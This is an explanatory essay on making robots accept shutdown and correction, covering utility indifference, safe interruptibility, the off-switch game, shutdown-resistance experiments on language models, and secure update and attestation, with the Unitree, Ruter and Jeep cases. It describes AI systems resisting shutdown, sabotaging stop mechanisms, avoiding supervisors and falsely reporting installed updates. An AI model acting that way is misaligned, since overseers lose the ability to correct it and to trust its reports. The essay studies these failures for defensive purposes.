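Suppose a delivery robot's planner maximises parcels delivered per day. The robot delivers 100 now, but an update waiting at its charging dock will make it slow down near pedestrians, which cuts the number to 80. If skipping the dock means five fewer deliveries because of lost charge, the planner scores skipping at 95 and docking at 80, so the robot stays away. Because the planner scores every future by its present objective, the robot would avoid the dock without any survival instinct, and even if the planner could predict that the engineers had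 always wanted a more careful robot.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and remain correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

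Penalising resistance, for example by deducting 50 parcels whenever the robot skips the dock, deters only the methods the penalty covers. The planner would still gain from avoiding the update in other ways, such as arriving with too little charge to install it. Soares and colleagues therefore want a design that removes the incentive to resist.

### Paying a robot to stop

They study a simpler problem, in which people only want to stop the robot. A fixed reward for stopping is hard to set. If the robot expects 50 points from carrying on, a reward of 10 gives it a reason to block the stop button. A reward of 100 gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving. (Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defend building systems that want to be off, arguing that one that escaped control would shut down instead of harming people.)

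Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, adjusts the reward so that the robot expects the same score either way. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, $U_N$ is the score for normal work, $U_S$ is the score for shutting down properly, and a is what the robot does before anyone decides whether to press the button:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

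$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$$

The compensation term f(a) is the score the robot would have expected from working minus the score it expects from shutting down. If these are 50 and 10, the compensation is 40, and the robot expects 50 whether or not somebody presses the button. It therefore has no reason to give up even a small part of its score to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody presses the button, f(a) is fixed, so the robot can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

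Unfortunately, the compensation also makes up for what the robot would lose by damaging the stop mechanism. For example, a warehouse robot that writes the program for a conveyor could save a little time by leaving out the code that obeys stop commands.

| Conveyor program | Expected from working | Expected from shutting down | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop commands | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
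| Ignores stop commands | 51 | −1,000 | 1,051 | 51 |

The robot chooses the second program. The compensation cancels the penalty for a conveyor that won't stop, however large that penalty is, and the robot gains one point whether or not anyone presses the button.

Another flaw in the method is that the robot plans as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. They think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but they consider the failure to maintain the stop mechanism harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it.

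### Learning from interruptions

A robot that never plans around its stop button can still learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages 0.5, ignoring the time spent going out. The robot learns to stay in and sort, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

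Their solution is to override the robot's actions instead of moving it by hand, and to keep the override out of what the robot learns. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Both Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the value Q of each action from the reward r plus the value of what comes next, discounted by γ:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

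Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next situation, even if an operator forced the robot to do something else, so its estimate for going outside still reflects the value of carrying a box. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, so forced returns to the warehouse lower its estimate for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it eventually learns to act as if no further interruption will occur. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

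*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives a general model of learning under overrides. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the paper shows that one version of Sarsa ignores overrides, while another tries to disable the off switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents that learn together and that operators can interrupt separately, which is closer to how a fleet works.

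The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep exploring every situation, so while it is learning, a press of the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it. Under one permitted schedule, the button fails one time in ten in a situation the robot has met 100 times, and one time in a hundred in a situation it has met 10,000 times. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but not beside a person. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which directly adjust the robot's rules for choosing actions, can always be made safe in this way.

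Operators who train policies on fleet data should record remote stops separately from ordinary failures. If an operator rewarded only successful attempts, as Wang, Li and colleagues did, and also counted every remote stop as a failure, the policy could learn to avoid whatever tends to precede a stop. That would be useful if it learned to avoid dangerous movements, but it could also learn to keep the robot out of aisles where supervisors can see it, which would be harmful.

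A robot that ignores future interruptions won't prepare for them. Before an update scheduled for 2 a.m., for example, a robot should put down its load and avoid starting a long job. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Letting a person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

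Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges accurately would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The off switch raises the expected value because the person has information that the robot lacks.

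| Robot's belief about the action | Act | Switch off | Defer to an accurate person | Defer to a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a person who never errs, and loses one point on average by deferring to a person who errs one time in ten, so it prefers to bypass the switch in the second case. With the same payoffs and error rate, a robot would bypass the switch whenever it was more than about 95% sure that the action was good. The unsure robot in the first row would defer until the person's error rate reached about 43%, and above that rate it would switch itself off.

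Sometimes the robot should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain of what people want would use the same reasoning to override them, and it is the robot that most needs correcting. Making every robot very unsure of what people want would make it bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from.

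The result also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person, and that the person's decision is its only source of information. If it could learn as much another way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers define the goal wrongly. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug works best but would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people.

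Later papers refine the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models communication from the person to the robot and shows that the person has no incentive to lie. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticises training methods that combine all norms into one learned score, because they can't guarantee that obeying the off switch will take priority over the task. It proves that its own design is corrigible in a single round of a version of the game where neither side sees everything. For longer periods, it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the errors in learning and planning are small. Applying that limit to a robot would require measuring those errors in the conditions where the robot works.

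In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that theorems predicting that agents will resist shutdown often leave out the request to stop. Thornley (2024), for example, proves that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better by continuing to run. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that an emphatic request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that an agent which respects people's wishes would also care about defying them. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

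This reply is convincing only for agents whose objective takes into account the harm or the wishes in question. The delivery robot could correctly infer from a stop request that it is frightening pedestrians, but its planner counts only parcels, so the information would not change its plan. Thorstad accepts that indifference to human preferences would weaken his argument, but says that those who predict catastrophe need to show that such indifference is likely.

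### Accepting updates without losing performance

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates. It first gives the robot a free option to refuse them, so that it no longer has a reason to spend effort on preventing them. It then rewards each action as if the robot had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

$$R_C(s, a, \text{choice}) = Q_G(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the choice is to accept} \\ 0 & \text{if it is to refuse} \end{cases}$$

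Here $Q_G$ is the robot's prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal G. In Hudson's example, the direct route to a target passes a spot where a shutdown request may arrive, and a detour leads to a button that disables such requests. The values below are illustrative and assume δ = 1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
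| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Detour to the button, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

With the transformed goal, the robot takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if asked. It receives its reward when it selects an action, before the outcome, and considers only that immediate reward, so it gains nothing later by protecting its goal. Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance until somebody requests an update. In small simulated grid worlds, agents trained this way usually showed the intended behaviour in a shutdown test, while those trained with the alternatives almost never did.

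An extension addresses the conveyor program problem by penalising the robot for creating other agents that don't accept updates. But it needs a list of the actions that create such agents, which would be difficult to write for a robot that can program other machines. The method also can't undo damage done before anyone requests an update, and the robot may still block an update by accident. A robot that accepts every update from its official channel will also accept harmful ones from whoever controls that channel.

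Another approach trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this can reduce performance. In his example, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. A neutral agent chooses the longer game only half the time, however many more coins it offers. A robot trained this way might skip recharging half the time, even with a full day of deliveries ahead.

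### What shutdown experiments show

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that several leading language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some cases even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism. Researchers disagree about why.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) attributes such behaviour to conflicting instructions. The models had been told both to complete a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, the three models they tested complied every time, even when told they would be wiped and replaced. The researchers do not claim the clearer wording would work everywhere, and they think the models may have suspected they were being tested.

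A commenter on that work replied that people are worried about exactly this kind of reasoning, where a model interferes with a shutdown because it would prevent a task, whether or not a clearer instruction can override it. The two views are compatible, because the experiments are weak evidence that models value their own survival but do show that some models will interfere with a shutdown to complete a task. In a robot, that could be dangerous whatever the explanation, because customers will give it ambiguous instructions. An operator should at least state that a stop command outranks every task, and test that the robot obeys it when a task is half finished.

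### Keeping the stop path out of the policy's reach

How much of this applies to a robot depends on what its software can represent. Soares and colleagues note that a simple agent is easy to stop with a button, and that the difficulty begins when the agent can consider disabling the button. A VLA model that only outputs movements doesn't calculate how a software update would affect its future score. It may fail to stop because of a bug or because training taught it to avoid interruptions, but not because it planned to keep its objective. The delivery robot's planner, by contrast, can predict what will happen at the dock. A robot that plans its day with a language model could make a similar prediction if it can read its maintenance schedule.

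Both kinds of robot benefit from a stop and update path that the policy can't change. A safety controller can stop the robot whatever the policy commands, and a separate program could install updates, with hardware protection against tampering. A planner that predicts an unwelcome update then can't delete the installer or ignore the stop signal. The separation also compensates for a weakness of utility indifference, because the robot no longer has to maintain its own stop mechanism. Hudson's method doesn't discourage a robot from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the robot, so it also needs an update system that the robot can't disrupt without at least a slight disadvantage to itself.

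Even with a separate path, the planner still decides where the robot goes, so it could drive the robot out of radio range or bring it to the dock with a flat battery. An operator can make the robot stop safely after a few minutes without contact, so that driving out of range wouldn't let it keep running, but then a network failure could halt many robots at once. The planner may also influence what people see, for example by reporting an unrepaired fault as repaired. Preventing that requires evidence about the robot that doesn't come from the planner.

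## Delivering an update and proving what each unit runs

A robot that readily accepts correction will also accept a harmful update unless it can verify who sent it. Its software may also report to the operator that an update succeeded when it didn't. Cryptography helps with both problems, but it can't show that an update was good.

Suppose a warehouse robot, unit 17, runs release 41 of its manufacturer's software. The manufacturer has just finished release 42, which contains a retrained policy, the code that prepares camera images for it, and new firmware for the chip that controls the motors.

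### Hashes and signatures

The manufacturer first calculates a hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single weight from 0.31 to 0.32 produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash. The robot can therefore hash the file it receives and compare the result with the hash the manufacturer published.

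This helps only if the published hash is genuine, so the manufacturer signs it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and stores the public key on every robot:

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(\text{file})) \qquad\qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(\text{file}),\, s) = \text{true or false}$$

Here H(file) is the hash and s is the signature. Someone who takes a robot apart can read the public key, but can't use it to sign anything.

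A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key approved this exact file, but not that the file is the latest one or is compatible with the robot's other components. An attacker who controls the robot's network connection could send it last year's release 35, which has a valid signature but also a fault that the manufacturer has since corrected.

### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane, a standard for updating the software of ground vehicles, deals with such attacks. According to the standard, it could also work for drones and other connected devices. A mobile robot has much the same structure as a car, with a main computer and several smaller chips.

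Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the software files and signed descriptions of them, and people control it and change it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated online service that sends each unit instructions on what to install, using a database of every vehicle and its chips. The robot's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories list the same length and hashes for it.

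Each repository has four roles, and each role signs a different list.

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each software file |
| Snapshot | The version number of every Targets list that belongs to the current release |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest Snapshot list |

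A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of them, called a threshold. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key in a given year. If a role has three keys and needs two signatures, the chance of losing control of it is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a role with a single key. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they won't be if all three keys are in the same office. An early specification of TUF (The Update Framework), from which Uptane took its four roles, advises keeping the Root key offline and allows the Timestamp key to stay online, where a program needs it for routine signing.

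Unit 17's update begins with a report from the robot. Each chip records its identity; the name, length and hashes of its installed software; the latest time it can verify; and any attack it has detected. It adds a number that changes with every update cycle, so nobody can pass off an old report as new, and signs the report with its own key. The main computer signs the full set of reports and sends it to the Director.

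The Director compares the report with its database, finds that the robot is on release 41, and identifies which newer files are compatible with the robot's hardware and with each other. It then signs lists for this robot. The main computer checks the lists from the Director and the Image repository, compares the two, downloads the files and hashes them.

### Old, withheld and mismatched software

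Version numbers prevent an attacker from installing old software. Unit 17 stores the version number of the last copy of each list it accepted and rejects any lower number, so the lists for release 35 no longer work. Uptane also recommends giving each file a release counter that both repositories sign. Then even an attacker who has taken over the Director can't get an old file installed, because the Image repository's entry for it has a lower counter. A manufacturer that wants to roll back a fleet therefore has to republish the old software with a higher counter.

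Uptane puts an expiry date on every list so that a robot can detect when an update is being withheld. If the Timestamp list lasts a day, an attacker can keep sending today's list only until tomorrow, when the robot will reject it and record a possible attack. The robot needs a trustworthy clock, because if its clock is a day behind, it will still accept the old list. Detecting the attack also doesn't get the missing update to the robot. If the attacker blocks all traffic, the operator's best clue is that unit 17 has stopped sending reports.

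The Snapshot list protects against mismatched components. Suppose the motor supplier signs the Targets list for its own firmware, and an attacker combines the supplier's old list with the manufacturer's new one. Both lists have valid signatures, but the Snapshot for release 42 specifies a later version of the supplier's list, so the robot rejects the combination.

However, a matching Snapshot shows only that the lists belong together, not that the new policy works with the new motor firmware. That depends on the compatibility information people gave the Director. An attacker might also let the policy through but block the firmware inside the robot. The robot's next report would reveal the mismatch, but by then it might already be running the wrong pair, unless its installer refuses to start one without the other.

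### Two slots and a trial start

Installing genuine software can still leave a robot unable to start. The usual protection divides permanent storage into two slots, A and B. Unit 17 keeps running release 41 from slot A while the installer writes release 42 to slot B, so a power cut halfway through damages only the slot that isn't in use. Keeping two copies doubles the storage needed, so a policy with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 28 GB instead of 14 GB.

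A reply in hadiaali's forum thread describes a careful way to switch slots. The robot starts the new firmware once while the old version is still the default, and the operator changes the default only after the new firmware has passed its tests. If the new firmware hangs, turning the power off and on brings back the old version. A watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless working software keeps resetting it, can make this automatic.

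The health check during the trial start might confirm that every program is running, the cameras deliver images, messages arrive on time, and the policy gives the expected output for a few stored images. These checks would catch a corrupt file or a driver that doesn't match the camera. A policy that makes the robot grip soft packages too weakly would probably pass, because finding that fault takes proper behavioural tests.

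Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend continuing to monitor a vehicle after it switches to the new version and returning it to the previous one automatically if its measurements cross a set limit. A limit that is too strict will reverse good updates because of ordinary variation, while one that is too loose will leave bad updates in place.

### Why motor firmware is harder

Motor-control chips often have little memory. hadiaali was considering splitting each chip's memory equally between the running firmware and the next version. If there isn't room for both, the new firmware has to overwrite the old, and a power cut during the update can leave the chip with neither. Uptane recommends that such a chip first save its working firmware elsewhere, for example on the main computer. The chip also needs a small loader that the update never overwrites, so that it can still accept the saved copy.

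Some of these chips are too slow to run all of Uptane's checks. They may check only the Director's Targets list and rely on the main computer for the rest, which leaves them less protected if an intruder takes control of that computer.

Testing motor firmware is also more dangerous. The main computer can try out a new release while the robot stands still, but a fault in the motor firmware may appear only when a joint moves under load. While the motor's control chip restarts, nothing controls the joint, so a raised arm could drop and a humanoid could fall over. The robot therefore needs to put down its load and rest in a stable position before the update, and people need to stay out of reach during its first movements afterward.

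The firmware and the main software must also match. Another reply in hadiaali's thread suggested treating the two as one release and updating the motor chip only after the main computer has committed to its new software. But if the motor update fails, the robot is left with new software and old firmware unless the installer can return the main computer to slot A. It seems safer to start both new versions on trial and confirm them together. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe a similar arrangement for vehicles, where one program coordinates the update and reverses all of it if any component fails.

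### Remote attestation

After an update, each unit reports which release it is running. The operator can verify who signed the report, but an intruder who controls the unit's main computer and can use its signing key can sign a false one. Remote attestation reduces this risk by having trusted hardware produce the report.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives names to the parties involved. The robot is the attester. A server called the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the warehouse, the relying party could be the service that assigns jobs. The manufacturer supplies reference values, the hashes that a correct robot should report. It can also act as the endorser, which vouches for the robot's security chip.

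The process has five steps:

1. When the robot starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader then hashes the operating system, which can hash the policy file in turn. The security chip stores these measurements.
2. The verifier sends the robot a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
3. The security chip signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
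4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values for release 42.
5. If they match, the verifier tells the job service, which can start sending the robot work.

A common type of security chip, the trusted platform module, stores the measurements in a register that software can add to but can't freely rewrite:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, H(\text{component})\big)$$

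The symbol ∥ means the two numbers are joined end to end before hashing. Each value depends on all the earlier ones. A malicious bootloader can't hide by adding a false measurement later, because its own hash is already part of the result.

Measured start-up only records what ran. Many devices also use secure start-up, in which each program checks the next one's signature and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. If unit 17 had missed the update, secure start-up would still let it run release 41, because the manufacturer signed that release, but attestation would show that the unit was running the wrong release.

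The motor chip needs to measure its own firmware, because otherwise the main computer can report only the version it recorded installing there. Birkholz and colleagues describe devices with several parts, in which a lead attester collects signed evidence from the others and passes it on.

### Passing with the wrong behaviour

Suppose release 42 contains the gripper weights from the section on retraining, 9 for mass and −3 for softness. The manufacturer computes a reference hash from this file. Unit 17 installs the same file, computes its hash at start-up and reports it. The two hashes match, so the verifier passes the unit. Unit 17 then drops soft 2 kg packages because these weights make its grip too weak.

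Attestation worked correctly here. The reference value came from the faulty file, so the comparison couldn't reveal the fault.

A robot can also pass when the fault is in something the start-up code didn't measure, such as a map downloaded an hour later, a speed limit held by a cloud service, or a camera knocked out of alignment. An operator needs to know which files the measurements cover before treating a pass as evidence.

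### Weights that change after start-up

Suppose unit 17 starts at 6 a.m. and measures the policy file correctly. At 9 a.m. a faulty program overwrites part of the robot's memory, changing the weight for mass from 9 to 5. The robot then grips a hard 2 kg box with 10 N instead of 18 N. At 10 a.m. the verifier sends a fresh nonce. The security chip signs the 6 a.m. measurement together with the new nonce, so the robot passes.

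The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after 10 a.m., but not that anything measured the weights after that time. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may save values at start-up and sign them much later, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh. They add that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a verifier can only limit how old the evidence is.

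Hashing the weights in memory while the robot is idle is a better defence than restarting it before each check. A restart would reload the correct weights from storage, so the robot would pass and the operator would never learn that it had spent hours working with the wrong ones. The hashing program should be one that the policy and the software running alongside it can't alter. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 14 GB policy would take 14 seconds. The robot could also mark that memory as read-only once the weights are loaded, which would prevent many accidental changes.

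When robots learn individually, no single reference value fits them all, because each robot's weights are supposed to change. The operator could approve and record a separate hash for every robot after each round of learning. Or it could confine learning to a small add-on with its own recorded hash, so that one reference value still covers the shared network. In either case, the operator can use the hash to confirm that a robot has the recorded file, but not to find out what the robot learned.

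### What a stolen key permits

If a manufacturer signs its updates with one key and has no other checks, whoever steals the key can install any software on every robot that accepts it. The thief could replace the policy, disable the cameras, or install a new public key so that the robots reject the manufacturer's fixes.

Under Uptane, the damage a thief can do depends on which keys they have. The table assumes that the main computer runs all of Uptane's checks and that the manufacturer uses release counters.

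| What the thief controls | What the thief can do to unit 17 |
|---|---|
| The Director's Timestamp key and the robot's network connection | Hide new releases from it |
| All the Director's keys | Choose which genuine files it installs, but not install older or altered ones |
| The Image repository's Targets key alone | Install nothing, because the other lists won't match |
| The keys of both repositories | Install any software |

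A thief with the Director's keys could still cause harm by choosing genuine files that don't work together. If the Image repository also held a test version with the speed limits removed, the thief could make robots install it. Test software therefore belongs in a separate repository whose keys customers' robots don't trust.

The Root role lets the manufacturer recover from stolen keys by signing a new Root list that replaces them. Each robot accepts the new list only if enough of the old Root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. A robot that has spent a year in a storeroom can download every Root list it missed, in order, and check each against the one before it. But if the thief has enough Root keys to meet the threshold, the robots can't distinguish the thief's list from the manufacturer's, and somebody would probably have to visit them.

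None of these checks helps if the manufacturer signs malicious software. An intruder in the company's build system could alter release 42 before anyone calculates its hash, and every later check would pass. Uptane explicitly leaves these attacks to other tools, such as in-toto, which is meant to protect the steps that turn source code into a finished file.

### Unitree: a way around the update system

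An attacker who can gain full control of a robot through another connection may not need the update system. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed such a flaw in the wireless set-up feature of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range without any action by their owners.

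The most serious consequence for remote correction is that an intruder could block a robot's firmware updates without the owner noticing. A fix might then reach all the healthy robots but miss the infected ones. The infected robots could also falsely report that they had installed it, since the intruder would control the reporting software. Attestation by a separate chip could expose this, but the robot would still need a way to recover.

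Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog inside protected hardware that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the device is healthy. On a humanoid, the watchdog would have to bring the robot to a stable position before restarting it. It would also need to tolerate a lost connection for some time, or a network failure could restart every robot in the building.

Makris and Finisterre said they contacted Unitree in May and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It also said that it designs its robots for offline use by default (Pandaily, 2025). Offline use is a weak defence against a flaw that attackers can reach over Bluetooth, and it makes a robot harder to repair remotely. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners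 to turn Bluetooth off and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. IEEE Spectrum described a demonstration by researchers, so its article is evidence that such an attack was possible but doesn't establish how often attacks happened.

Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in their conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit* that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. In *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News reported that Unitree had fixed a cloud fault in July that had allowed access to other people's robots, but found no Unitree guidance identifying a firmware version that fixed the two remaining flaws. Attestation is useful for security fixes only if the manufacturer publishes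 which version contains which fix. Otherwise, an owner can know exactly which version a robot is running and still not know whether it is safe.

### Ruter: access that the manufacturer already has

A manufacturer already has the key to its own products. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the neighbouring Akershus region, tested how much access this gives a bus maker. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a mine, where no outside signals could reach them.

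The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. Yutong could access its own bus directly for updates and diagnostics, and could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply over the mobile network. Ruter, the operator, concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The buses have human drivers, and nobody can drive them remotely. Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025).

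The test showed a capability, and Ruter didn't claim that Yutong had ever misused it. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) noted that the connection wasn't concealed, whereas one would expect a secret means of disabling buses to be hidden. The Danish operator Movia said the Norwegian findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is compatible with Ruter's conclusion if "control" means driving, because a manufacturer could shut off the power without being able to steer.

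Yutong's reply is harder to reconcile with the test. According to a summary of Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. That may accurately describe Yutong's practice, but Ruter was asking what the company could do, and a promise to request approval doesn't stop someone willing to break it. If the bus itself rejected any update without the operator's signature, even a dishonest employee or an intruder in Yutong's systems would need the operator's approval. An intrusion is a realistic concern because experts found vulnerabilities, since fixed by the provider, in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use.

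Ruter's defences include firewalls that keep control of the buses local and stricter requirements for future purchases. Ruter also delays incoming signals so it can examine updates before they reach a bus. Isolating the bus is fairly easy because its critical systems have only one connection to the outside. Ruter warned that isolation will become harder as vehicles gain more driver assistance and autonomy, because their systems will depend more on one another.

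Examining updates will also become less informative, because a specialist who can read a change to a battery controller's code can't tell from a new set of neural network weights how the vehicle will drive. Ruter would have to try the new weights on a test vehicle first, and the rest of the fleet would go without the correction until testing was finished.

### Who should be able to approve an update

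Uptane can require more than two repositories to approve a file. A bus operator or warehouse could therefore run its own repository, and its vehicles would install only software that both it and the manufacturer had signed. A thief who stole all the manufacturer's keys still could not install software on them without the customer's approval. But a customer who ignores an urgent safety fix, or loses its own key, can leave a dangerous robot uncorrected.

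One way to limit this problem might be to let the manufacturer alone impose restrictions, such as lowering a robot's top speed or barring it from working near people, while still requiring both signatures for any change to the policy. But Ruter was concerned that a manufacturer could stop Ruter's buses, and a city that depends on them may not want any outside company to have that power. The operator might instead keep sole authority to stop the fleet and agree in its contract to act on a safety warning within a fixed time.

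Few households could judge whether to sign an update for a humanoid robot. Most would approve whatever the manufacturer sent, so their signature would add little protection. An independent testing organisation could hold the second key instead, but it would need enough staff to examine each update quickly, and attackers would target its keys.

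## How one update can endanger a whole fleet

A correctly signed update can still contain a mistake, and a manufacturer that installs it on every robot gives them all the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, because one cause makes many units fail in the same way. (A malicious update with a valid signature would spread just as easily.)

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots, and worn parts stop each one on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. On average one robot stops per day, and more than five stop on only about one day in 1,700, so a few technicians can cope. Now suppose the parts never wear out, but a software fault stops all the robots together on one day in a thousand. Each robot is as reliable as before, but the warehouse would typically run for years without trouble and then lose all 1,000 robots on the same day.

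Spare robots don't protect a fleet from a faulty update if they run the same software. A second computer inside each robot doesn't help either if it runs the same program on the same sensor readings.

### How a connectivity update cut drive power

A well-documented example comes from cars with human drivers. On 10 October 2025, Jeep, a Stellantis brand, released an over-the-air update for the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. It changed the software in the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. Some cars lost drive power after their owners installed it. One shut off at 70 mph on an interstate, according to Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (2025). The owner reached the shoulder and eventually got the car going again, but it failed again after about five miles.

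The telematics box exchanges messages with the hybrid control processor, which WardsAuto describes as the car's central computer. Incomplete communication between the two could make the processor reset, and a reset on the road could cut the power without warning, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which Stellantis's American subsidiary filed with NHTSA. The report doesn't explain why the communication was incomplete or why this made the processor reset.

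The car's connection exists mainly for convenience. According to The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update*, it lets owners start the car from an app, plan routes around the remaining electric range and receive reports on the vehicle's health. Yet an update to a communications component affected the propulsion system. That component plays no part in steering, braking or accelerating, so an engineer who tested only the functions the update was supposed to change could easily have missed the fault. Finding it required driving the complete car with the new software.

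Jeep cancelled the update that evening, but its support team told owners on a forum that it couldn't remove copies their cars had already downloaded. A safer design would have each car check with the server immediately before installing that the update is still approved, so that a cancellation also stops copies that have already been downloaded.

*Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025) reports that Jeep restored the previous version with a second update on Saturday evening. Owners had to accept the first update on the screen, but the second installed automatically. It needed good mobile coverage, and Jeep advised owners to leave the car on for at least ten minutes. If the faulty software had also broken the mobile connection, which the car's telematics box provides, each car would probably have needed a visit to a dealer.

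Jeep told owners to restart the car afterwards and check that the instrument cluster showed no fault and displayed "Ready". But owners couldn't tell from the infotainment screen which version of the telematics software the car had, because neither update changed the version number shown there. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers*, found that some owners had their cars towed to dealers and were still without them a week later.

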